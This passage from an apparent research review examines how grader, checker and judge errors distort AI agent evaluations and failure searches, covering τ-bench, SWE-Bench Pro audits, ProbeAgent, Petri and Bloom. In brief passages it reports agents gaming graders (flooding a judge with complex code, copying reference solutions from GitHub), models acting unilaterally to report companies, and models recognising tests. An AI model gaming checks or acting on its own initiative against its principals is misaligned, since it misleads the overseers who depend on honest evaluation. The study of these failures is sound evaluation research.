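In Chen's runs the defect hid failures, but it could also lead the search to report failures that didn't happen. When the τ-bench grader replays the reference solution, it changes the database and also adds the solution's actions to the record of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent correctly refunds the $40 order once, and the reference solution also contains one refund call. If the search then applies a rule allowing only one refund call per order, it finds two in the record and reports a double refund.

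This would happen on every refund task the agent handled correctly, so it is the kind of persistent error a guided search collects. The conditions for it occur in practice. Chen cites an earlier report of leftover reference actions in 1,523 of 2,334 public airline records.

Judges can also create failures if the software that prepares their input is faulty. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that turned records of runs into text for a judge. The program copied the agent's messages but left out the tool calls, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank. According to the benchmark's labels, the agent had acted correctly in 27 of the blank steps.

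The researchers asked each judge twice whether a step was a mistake and counted the step as marked only if the judge answered "yes" both times. When the text ended at the step in question, Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" at least once on every blank step. GPT-5.6 Luna marked 22 of the 27 correct blank steps as mistakes, although it could not see what the agent had done. Restoring the tool calls reduced the number of correct steps it marked as mistakes from 23 to 7, out of 30 in total.

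Xia and colleagues then planted 19 faults in the same software, such as a file changed after the last check. Three added controls stop the process when a step fails, check each file again before use, and match every tool result to a call. They stopped 18 of the faults before a judge would have read anything, and the remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran. Both existing checkers had accepted a tool result that no call had produced. Their code was separate but followed the same written plan, so the second checker gave less protection than it seemed to.

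### Mistakes planted in correct runs

Planting mistakes in the runs tests the oracle more directly. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs from AppWorld, the simulated collection of apps, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a web browser. Of the edited runs, 261 left out part of the work or entered a wrong value. The task checkers rejected 252 of them. In the other nine, the edit was harmless because the form already contained the requested value.

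The checkers did much worse when the agent did everything it was asked and also something extra. In one AppWorld task, an agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The checker passed a run that sent one of the requests twice, so a failure search that used it would have missed this error, which is much like the double refund. The same happened in all six tasks built from two templates. In WorkArena, when the checker ran once, after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field.

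For AppWorld, Abrich added one test per template that counts the new records. These tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how often they affect agents' runs. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage digital tokens, gives some evidence from unedited runs. Checking only the final state passed 63 of 3,195 recorded runs that a grader of the full run rejected, and 43 of the 63 contained forbidden approvals.

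A judge can mark many runs with planted mistakes as failures without detecting the mistakes, so researchers also need to test it on the original runs. *trajectory-judge* planted 300 mistakes in correct runs at a simulated refund desk. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four kinds of mistake that left the reply unchanged, it marked between 34% and 76% of the runs as failures. The text it read was identical to that of the correct runs, which it marked just as often, so it had not detected these mistakes. Mohammadi, who ran the study, therefore subtracts the rate of marks on the correct originals from the rate on the altered runs. The difference is Youden's *J* for matched pairs of runs, and it was zero for this judge. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the mistakes of these four kinds and marked none of the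 100 correct runs as failures.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also pairs each altered record with a control. For example, it deletes a successful tool call from one copy of the record and keeps it in the other.

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the checker of KernelBench, a benchmark for small programs that run on graphics processors. They generated 10,303 faults by rule and scored the checker on the 7,384 for which they had a valid input that exposed the fault. It missed 16.9% of these faults overall. The rate was 8.7% for arithmetic faults and 78.6% for precision faults. In one task, the correct outputs average 0.0000025 and the checker allows an error of 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes. A stricter oracle can miss fewer failures but report more false ones.

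Testing with more extreme inputs catches more faults, but it also magnifies rounding differences between correct programs. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that uses such inputs, it rejected correct programs 107 times. A failure search that keeps making its configurations harsher runs a similar risk of counting correct behavior as failure.

### What planted faults cannot show

Chen wrote both the checks and the faults, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 is weak evidence of how well the checks catch faults that nobody thought of. Two of the three targets use the same grading code. Chen also tried to apply the checks to AppWorld, but that benchmark builds its reference end state only inside its own program. An outside tester could not reconstruct that state, so Chen could not run the control, which the reference solution must pass.

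Agents sometimes find faults that testers did not plant. *Gaia2* (2026) tests its grader on reference actions altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. During training with an early version of the grader, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions. This overwhelmed the judge inside the grader, which then passed wrong runs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied graders with realistic bugs for mathematics, tool calls and code. Automated searches found the wrong answers that the bugs let through and turned them into high-scoring behaviour.

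Planted mistakes may also be easier to detect than real ones. In *trajectory-judge*, the step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 runs in which Mohammadi had made the agent stop too early. When a language model controlled the agent, 13 of 60 runs stopped too early, and the judge flagged only six of them.

A correct rule is also not enough if no test triggers the fault. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted defects in the tools that agents use and checked the tools against their documentation. Their method missed most of the defects. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, a rule covered the defect but none of the test calls revealed it.

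Above all, these experiments cannot show whether the specification itself is right. Suppose the shop's policy excludes a $5 delivery charge from refunds, but the task's writer overlooked this and set the expected refund at the full $40. The reference solution refunds $40 and passes, and an agent that does nothing fails. Grading does not change the state, and repeating it gives the same result. The oracle passes all eight checks, yet it fails every agent that follows the policy and refunds $35.

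*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an error of this kind. The checker's expected answers came from the reference program itself, so the two agreed perfectly even though the program's timing contradicted an example in the specification. The researchers noticed the error only when three language models produced identical logs that differed from the expected one.

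Agreement among failed runs is therefore a good reason to examine the oracle, but it does not prove the oracle wrong. In another case from the same study, which involved the area of a polygon whose sides crossed, four solutions agreed on a number that differed from the correct reference. The program that produced the expected answer had repaired the shape before measuring it, but the grading program had not.

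## Audits of graders in benchmarks and deployed systems

Unlike researchers who plant faults, auditors examine graders that people already rely on, without knowing beforehand what is wrong with them. Most of the errors that audits found in 2026 caused graders to report sound work as failures, but in one deployed system the errors hid failures.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro's public set has 731 coding tasks from the history of real software projects. An agent gets a project's code and a description of a change, and its solution must pass hidden tests. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

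Earlier benchmarks of this type had the same problem. In 2024, annotators reviewed a sample of tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions (*Multi-step SWE*, 2026). A screened version, SWE-bench Verified, followed. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

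An automated filter first checked each task's description, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, agents searched the project's code, ran tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the human review, five experienced software engineers assessed each task, forming their own opinions before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

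The defects fell into four groups:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the description never mentions.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.
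- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

Only low-coverage tests hide failures. Every other defect on the list can fail an agent that did exactly what it was asked.

The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which hides failures. The engineers chose it as the main defect for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review for 4.1%. If each task counts once, that leaves 24.7% and 23.3% of the tasks with defects that create failures, or about a quarter in both reviews. These defects don't fail every run. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if a quarter of the tasks rejected every solution. Some models presumably guessed the expected details, or found or remembered the original fix.

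The estimate leaves out any defects in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so it is also unclear how often they would call a sound task broken. OpenAI also had a stake in the result because, according to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

However, the benchmark's makers also found widespread defects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision by Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

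| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 247 | Creates failures |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 141 | Creates failures |
| Tests that check too little | 34 | Hides failures |
| Instructions that give away the solution | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
| Instructions that contradict the tests | 15 | Creates failures |
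| Other | 21 | No confirmed defect |

The share of tasks that were broken may be lower than two thirds, because for 223 tasks the only specific change was to grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, and the old files may have graded most solutions correctly. Two model-based audits flagged 200 tasks, but the engineers who checked them rejected the flags on 45 as false alarms.

The clearest evidence of harm is a fault that caused 44 failed runs across two agents. If an agent edited a file that the hidden tests also changed, the old grader could not install the tests and recorded a failure. After the repair, no run failed for this reason. Repairing the instructions also helped. In one group of 27 tasks, every agent set-up had failed the same 18 before the repairs. Afterwards, all the frontier agents solved 15 of those 18.

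The best agent now solves all but four of the 642 tasks in the revised set (99.4%). It may have memorized some solutions, since the original fixes were public before the models were trained. Still, an agent this strong has so few real failures that a search on the original tasks would probably find mostly benchmark defects.

The original set-up also hid failures. Agents had internet access, and one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those 351 tasks.

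VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro that measured errors per solution rather than per task. The auditor, Datacurve, makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. Ten agent set-ups each made three runs on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and a language model judged which solutions were correct. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. With those error rates, if an agent really failed a tenth of its runs, about 70% of its reported failures would be spurious. But the rates depend on the language model's judgement, and with only 30 tasks, a few bad tests could account for much of the 24%.

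Datacurve found much lower error rates for DeepSWE, whose graders rejected 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. Yet *Veritas* reports that the graders for 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks give full marks to a reference solution with one piece removed. Both results can be true if agents seldom leave out just that piece.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a model-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, found many whose tests barely checked the requested change. It also found one whose tests require a bug. The original developers had made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied their tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

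### What programs and reviewers missed

OpenAI's engineers and agents often disagreed about what was wrong with a task. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested more directly what human and AI reviewers each overlook. Their program, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and asks it to find errors and contradictions.

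BenchGuard was first applied to the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to validate. It found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers later confirmed. One task told agents to analyse a file called "ecg_1000hz.csv", while the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that describes molecules as text, but the grading script checked for the drugs' names. An agent that followed either task's instructions would fail.

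BenchGuard found all 12 of these defects itself, so they can't show how much it missed. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test because experts had already revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model exactly identified 13 of them. Five models together exactly identified 20 and partly identified three more. All five missed the remaining issue, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio".

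In another task, all five models found a flaw that the experts had not recorded. The instructions referred to "all significantly differentially expressed genes", but the reference solution dropped two samples, a step the instructions didn't mention. An agent that kept all the data could get a different answer and fail. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author knew why the samples had to be dropped and didn't notice that the instructions left this out.

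BenchGuard cost less than $15 for all five models on the 50 tasks, but people have to check its output. Of its 383 findings, 111 at least partly matched an issue that the experts had found. Another 24 described strong contradictions, covering five distinct problems. The remaining two thirds were mostly minor requests for clarification, general complaints about grading, or objections to defensible choices of method. Sorting the findings that matched no expert revision took less than an hour.

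These findings prompted repairs to ScienceAgentBench. After the repairs, four of five reported results for small Qwen models rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. The old graders had apparently rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incorrect ones, though the net effect on these models' scores was small.

### Runs that nobody graded

The software that applies a grading rule can produce a wrong verdict even if the task is sound and the rule is correct. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards from their published records, without running any agents.

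The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two kinds of controlling software: Tool-Calling, which was designed for the benchmark, and the Generalist, which works on many benchmarks. Across nine models, the Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. General-purpose software seemed to be much less accurate.

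The difference came from how conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. HAL stored a score of zero for these runs. It graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and applied its normal grading rule to every run. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap disappeared.

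Most of that increase came from tasks that only require reading the database. The rule passes those tasks whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. The regraded scores therefore make the comparison between the two programs fair, but don't prove that the Generalist answered the customers correctly. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, where the Generalist's success rate rose from 28% to 33%. HAL had recorded 23 ungraded runs of these tasks as failures even though the agent had made the required change.

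A failure search with this fault would collect every run that ended in the wrong way, unless it recorded those runs as "undecided". Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored. Readers would have seen the problem immediately if a success rate of 30% had appeared next to a note that the grader had scored only 51% of the runs.

Liu found a second error in τ²-bench, which lets users regrade old records with newer software. Some of its telecom runs use a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The regrading program identified this mode by one specific agent name, but four files used a slightly different one. The program therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. It printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in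 one case from 99% to 17%. Another file, with the expected name, kept its original score, so the name check was almost certainly the cause.

Deliberate changes to a grader can also change results. A τ²-bench release revised the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older runs with the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, in both directions. A list of failures is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the oracle version used.

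HAL's maintainers reproduced the grading error and added a warning to the leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report, but left the old scores in place.

### A gate that ignored its judge

Errors in deployed systems can be harder for outsiders to find, because companies seldom publish their records. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic *gate* gives each test conversation a pass or a fail. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while a person who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. (The "one in five" in the title comes from a smaller batch, in which the system captured two of nine recurring problems.)

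The system also had a judge, which scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The judge could add a note about a suspected bug. In a separate set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of which described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no category for these problems, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". For example, when a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order, the agent should first check the cart for dairy, but the judge recorded these cases under "brand voice".

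The gate did not use the judge's scores, so better categories alone would not have changed the verdicts. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. All 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. A failure search that used this gate as its oracle would have found many hangs but no mistaken orders.

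Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its findings. This is plausible, but they did not check each of the judge's notes against a human label. Two people independently labeled 80 conversations, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%). The judge had written a note on 57% of the conversations it graded. If the two sets are comparable and the human labelers missed few defects, about two thirds of the notes were false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note might then hide fewer failures but report many spurious ones.

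The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the missing failures. When the reported failure rate *p* is zero, the formula becomes

θ = (Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For an oracle that is better than chance, this is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. But the gate cannot detect a mistaken order, so its sensitivity to such defects is 0 and its specificity is 1. The formula then gives 0/0, and any true failure rate would fit the observed rate of zero equally well.

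A result of zero marked failures can be informative if the tester knows that the oracle catches some failures. Suppose an oracle catches 20% of failures and marks none in 100 independent runs. The real failure rate is then below about 15%, with 95% confidence. If a gate ignores the relevant evidence, testers can estimate the rate only by having people read a random sample of conversations.

The study covers one system, and the people who operate it wrote the paper. The conversations came from a program weighted toward difficult situations, so defects may be rarer with real customers. Only one analyst confirmed the 23 defects, but the finding that the gate did not use the judge's output does not depend on those labels.

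### How common such defects are

These results don't show how common defects are in unaudited graders, because auditors tend to choose prominent benchmarks or systems whose records they can obtain. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many benchmarks grade a run only when it ends, replay actions in the agent's environment, or update their graders while keeping old scores. These practices are a good reason to look for errors in other benchmarks, but they don't establish how often the errors occur.

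The closest thing to a survey is *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% for mathematics, 20.6% for agents and tool use, and 42.2% for safety.

People checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% entirely correct and 91% at least partly correct. The auditor also missed defects. An auditor using an earlier model exactly identified 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. The real share could therefore be higher or lower than 25.7%.

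Audit results also depend on what the auditor reads. On eight benchmarks, an auditor that saw records of agents' runs reported major problems in more tasks than one that read only the task files. On average, the auditor without those records found about half of the problems that the other called major. Similarly, Dan and colleagues examined failed runs and found 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of instructions and tests had missed.

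When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which suggests that the defects mostly caused failures. Scores would also rise if the auditor tended to flag hard tasks, but the researchers report a test that provides evidence against this explanation.

Wang and colleagues drew the 168 benchmarks from recent model releases and one machine learning conference, and left out benchmarks with subjective grading. The sample is not random, so their estimate is weak evidence about the private gates that companies use or the checkers that a failure search writes for its own tasks. Those checkers may run thousands of times before anyone reads them.

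## What failure-search tools report about their own results

Developers of failure-search tools often check their own findings, but they don't all check the same thing. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) presented an early example, ToolEmu. It used one language model to simulate the tools that an agent called and another to judge whether the agent had acted safely. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found.

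A failure from such a system can be spurious because the judge marked a correct run as a failure, or because the simulated tool behaved as no real tool would. Simulation makes a search easier, since nobody has to build a shop with a working order system, but it also adds a source of invalid tests. Later search tools try to catch invalid tests before they count a failure.

### Asking a planner whether the task is possible

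AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent only if a separate planner can complete the task. The agents in its experiments are mostly policies trained by trial and error for games and control problems, not language models. In four settings, Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks and gave the planner up to 30 minutes for each.

| Setting | Planner found a solution | Planner judged the task impossible | Time ran out |
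|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |
| Grid with lava tiles | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |

Across ten sets of 10,000 tasks in the main lava grid experiment, the standard agent failed an average of 6,815 per set. The planner classified all of these failed tasks as impossible, and the agent solved every task that the planner could solve. Without the planner, the search would have reported the impossible tasks as agent failures.

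The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write tasks on which the agent would probably fail. The same lava agent failed 8,793 of those 10,000 tasks. This agent had solved every solvable task in the main experiment, so GPT-4o probably just wrote more tasks that were impossible. Mehta and colleagues suggest instead that such tasks expose weaknesses in specific situations, which may be true in other settings.

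The Flappy Bird results are much less informative because the planner reached no conclusion on 77% of the tasks. They also depend on the planner. A plain breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of actions before longer ones, classified only 20 of the same tasks as impossible and ran out of time on 8,569. In a fifth setting, a simulated walking robot failed about 7,880 of 10,000 tasks, but the planner could not determine which were possible because the simulator is not fully deterministic. A simulated customer who words each reply differently would cause the same problem.

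Even when a plan exists, the agent may have had no way to find it. The planner tries actions in a simulator and can undo bad ones, but an agent in a shop cannot. If a refund request has timed out and may be either lost or delayed, the planner will find the right response to each case. Whichever case the agent got wrong would then count as its failure, even though it could not tell the two apart.

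### How ProbeAgent screens its tests

ProbeAgent relies on a reference solution instead of a planner. Huang and colleagues start from benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed once and whose checkers a reviewer can read. The builder, GPT-5.6 Sol, turns each task into a new environment but keeps the original question and the required outcome. The new test must pass the known-answer controls for the reference solution and for doing nothing. A separate session of the same model then reviews the instructions and the checker, but it cannot run or repair anything. If it rejects the test, the builder has five rounds or 30 minutes to produce an acceptable version.

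Over 1,451 rounds, the two controls rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102 (58%) for disqualifying defects. The table lists the reviewer's main findings, which can overlap.

| Reviewer's finding | Rounds | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns credit without the intended work | 565 | Hides failures |
| The checker does not test the requested outcome | 323 | Can hide or create failures |
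| The checker imposes an unstated requirement | 255 | Creates failures |
| The instructions omit a rule that the task needs | 220 | Creates failures |
| Nobody can follow the instructions as written | 92 | Creates failures |
| The environment gives away the solution | 51 | Hides failures |

The controls miss shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor an inactive agent uses one. They also miss unstated requirements, such as an internal reason code on a refund, because whoever writes the reference solution knows what the checker requires.

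These numbers count rounds, so one troublesome test can be counted up to five times. They also depend on the reviewer's judgement, which the paper doesn't compare with human judgement. Since the builder and the reviewer are the same model, they may overlook the same defects.

Huang and colleagues manually audited 20 randomly chosen environments that had passed every check. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others had an ambiguous output format, for example a checker that required a particular spacing or field order that the instructions didn't mention. In total, 30% of the sample had one of these flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. Not all of these tests will produce spurious failures, because an agent may happen to use the format that the checker expects.

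Two other figures look more favourable, but neither measures the precision of the search. When Huang and colleagues sorted 940 failures by type, 95.0% concerned the task itself, 3.1% the controlling software and 1.9% formatting. However, a sound run that was marked as a failure because the expected answer was wrong could easily look like a failure at the task itself. Separately, two annotators read 30 failures and accepted 90% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned to those failures. They would presumably have rejected a description of a mistake that the agent hadn't made, so this is some evidence that the failures were real. But they also saw the checker's feedback, and they were asked to assess the descriptions, not the checker.

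In a pilot with 20 environments, every tested agent failed in ten. Huang and colleagues reran the reference solution in nine environments where every agent had failed, and it passed each time. Those tasks were therefore possible, but the agents may still have failed because of requirements known only to whoever wrote the reference solution.

### Does the failure happen again?

ProbeAgent tests its explanations of failures on sibling tasks. Each explanation identifies the mistake, the condition that triggered it and what the agent should have done instead. The sibling tasks keep the trigger, and a judge decides whether the agent makes the same mistake in them. The search runs the agent three times in each environment, and a task counts as a recurrence if the mistake appears in any of its runs. An explanation meets the criterion for recurring behaviour if the agent attempted at least three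 sibling tasks and repeated the mistake in at least two thirds of them.

The search produced 239 explanations and had the budget to test 119 of them.

| Result on the new tasks | Explanations | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks | 20 | 17% |
| Recurred in fewer tasks | 26 | 22% |
| Never recurred | 48 | 40% |
| Fewer than three tasks tested | 25 | 21% |

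Of the 239 explanations, 20 met the strict criterion for a confirmed pattern, 74 did not, and 145 have no result. Full testing could therefore have confirmed anywhere from 20 to 165 by that criterion. If any recurrence in a fully tested explanation is enough, the number of confirmed patterns rises from 20 to 46.

The 48 failures that never recurred may still be real. If an agent pays a customer twice, the money is lost even if the agent never does it again. ProbeAgent may also have misidentified the trigger. Suppose the agent retried the refund because the tool's description described retries as safe, but ProbeAgent attributed the retry to the timeout. New tasks in which an email tool times out would then lack the real cause.

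Even a correct trigger can fail this test by chance. Suppose the agent makes the mistake in 10% of runs that contain the trigger. The probability that it makes the mistake at least once in three runs of a new task is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Across three such tasks, the chance that the mistake never recurs is 0.73³, or about 39%, and the chance that it meets the two-thirds criterion is only 18%. The test works much better for common mistakes than for the rare ones that a failure search is often meant to find.

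Recurrence also doesn't prove that a failure was real, because errors in judging the agent can recur too. For example, if the first explanation is that the agent should have retried a refund, but the refund had already gone through, a careful agent will repeat this "mistake" in every new task.

### Petri and Bloom

Some current tools look for concerning behaviour, such as deception, instead of failed tasks. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools to try to bring out such behaviour. A judge then scores the transcript, and people use the highest scores to find the transcripts most worth reading. Anthropic called its first evaluation "very provisional" and advised combining the scores with careful reading.

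That release includes an experiment that does the opposite of ProbeAgent's recurrence test. After some models tried to report wrongdoing they found in a fictional company's files, the researchers removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's freedom to act independently generally reduced the attempts the most. Some models tried to report the company even when its secret was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Someone reading only the original transcripts could have concluded that these models were responding to serious harm.

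Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses three judges from different companies. Two auditors each run every tested model through 181 scenarios, which gives 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model. The judges may still share mistakes, and the announcement does not compare the scores with human labels. Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour. A failure count also depends on this. Even relative scores can be wrong if the judges' error rates differ between the tested models.

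The new version also screens the auditor's actions with a classifier, which flags implausible ones for rewriting before the tested model sees them. Together with more realistic scenarios, this screening cut by a median of 47% the rate at which Claude models showed that they knew they were being tested. However, several models also took fewer actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed opportunities to misbehave that were now less obvious. Counting such runs as passes would make a model look safer than the evidence warrants, because the model never faced the situation the test was about.

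Another way to make tests realistic is to begin with a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cuts recorded coding sessions partway through and has an auditor continue them. When a judge compared these audits with other real sessions, it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the sessions the audits started from 43% of the time and Petri audits built from scratch 29% of the time. The judges of behaviour read the whole session but assess only what happens after the cut, so they don't count the original agent's mistakes against the tested model. They also flag close calls. The share of runs they marked ranged from 1% to 94%, mostly depending on the scenario, which supports Anthropic's warning about absolute scores.

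Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a model shows a behaviour chosen by the researcher. It counts a run as showing the behaviour if the judge scores it at least 7 out of 10. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on models instructed to behave in ten unusual ways. For nine of the ten behaviours, the tool measured clearly higher rates in these models than in the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model also showed often. This is good evidence that Bloom responds to the behaviours it is meant to measure, but a judge that wrongly flagged a tenth of the runs without the behaviour could pass the same test.

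The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with their scores, where 1 means identical rankings. Correlation doesn't measure the judge's error rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would have a perfect correlation, but it would also count every run that people had scored 5 or 6. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores separately, and found the best agreement on the low and high ones. The sample is small, with only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours.

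Bloom's judge can also score how unrealistic or invalid a test was, so that researchers can remove the worst ones. In one experiment, removing them slightly raised the reported rate of the behaviour, because the bad tests had brought it out less often. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether an agent completed a task, since the judge may not be able to tell, so a search for double refunds would need a different oracle.

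Results also depend on which model runs the conversations. In tests of one planted behaviour, using the same scenarios and judge, the altered and unaltered models scored about six points apart with most models running the conversations, but only one point apart with GPT-5. A low count may therefore mean that the search was weak. Petri's third version includes Bloom, and Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make Petri's results more independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs also makes Inspect Scout, a tool for scanning transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a seven-step procedure for developing such scanners.

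### How reviewers choose which marks to read

A review of graded runs can give very different results depending on how reviewers select the runs. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, reviewers checked three passes and three failures for each of 12 systems and found no wrong verdicts among the 72 calls. They also checked 116 calls that they suspected had wrong verdicts and found 43 false failures and one missed failure. A third group of 40 calls contained one more false failure.

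The share of wrong verdicts is 0% in the first group, 38% in the second and 20% across all 228 calls. The first group included only 36 failures, so even a random sample of that size could easily have missed a false-failure rate of several percent. The second group overstates the error rate because reviewers chose suspicious calls, and the combined figure depends on how many calls they took from each group. The targeted search still traced 17 of the false failures to an outdated marker for interruptions and 13 to incorrect handling of tolerances, both of which developers can fix.

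A tool's reported precision also depends on who confirms the failures it marks. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), which tests systems that retrieve documents before answering, reports that 308 of 382 marked failures were real, a precision of 80.6%. But a majority vote of language models confirmed 302 of them, and people reviewed only the six cases that the models could not settle. If the models share the oracle's mistakes, the real precision could be considerably lower.

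Other confirmation methods gather new evidence. *LogicHunter* (2026) tests the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. When it flags a possible failure, its oracle looks up the documentation, inspects the running program and runs more code. For the double refund, a similar oracle could query the ledger instead of having a second judge read the same transcript.

### What to report with a failure count

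To interpret a failure count, readers need to know something about how the search produced it. The table shows an invented report for a search that tests the shop's refund agent.

| What to report | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs tried | 5,000, including 40 without a verdict | The same number of failures could come from a short search or a long one |
| Runs marked | 300 | This is the oracle's count before anyone checks it |
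| Marks reviewed, and how reviewers chose them | 100, at random | Only a random sample supports a simple estimate for the rest |
| Marks confirmed, and by whom | 60, by two people who read the refund ledger | This gives the precision of the reviewed marks |
| Failures reproduced | 35 of the 60 happened again within five reruns | This separates frequent failures from rare or unexplained ones |
| Oracle version | The checker's code, or the judge's model, prompt and threshold | A later version may give different verdicts on the same runs |

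A reader can estimate from this report that about 180 of the 300 marks are real failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 155 to 205. If the reviewers had picked the 100 most convincing marks, the reader would know only that at least 60 were real failures. Estimating how many failures the oracle missed would also require a sample of the unmarked runs.

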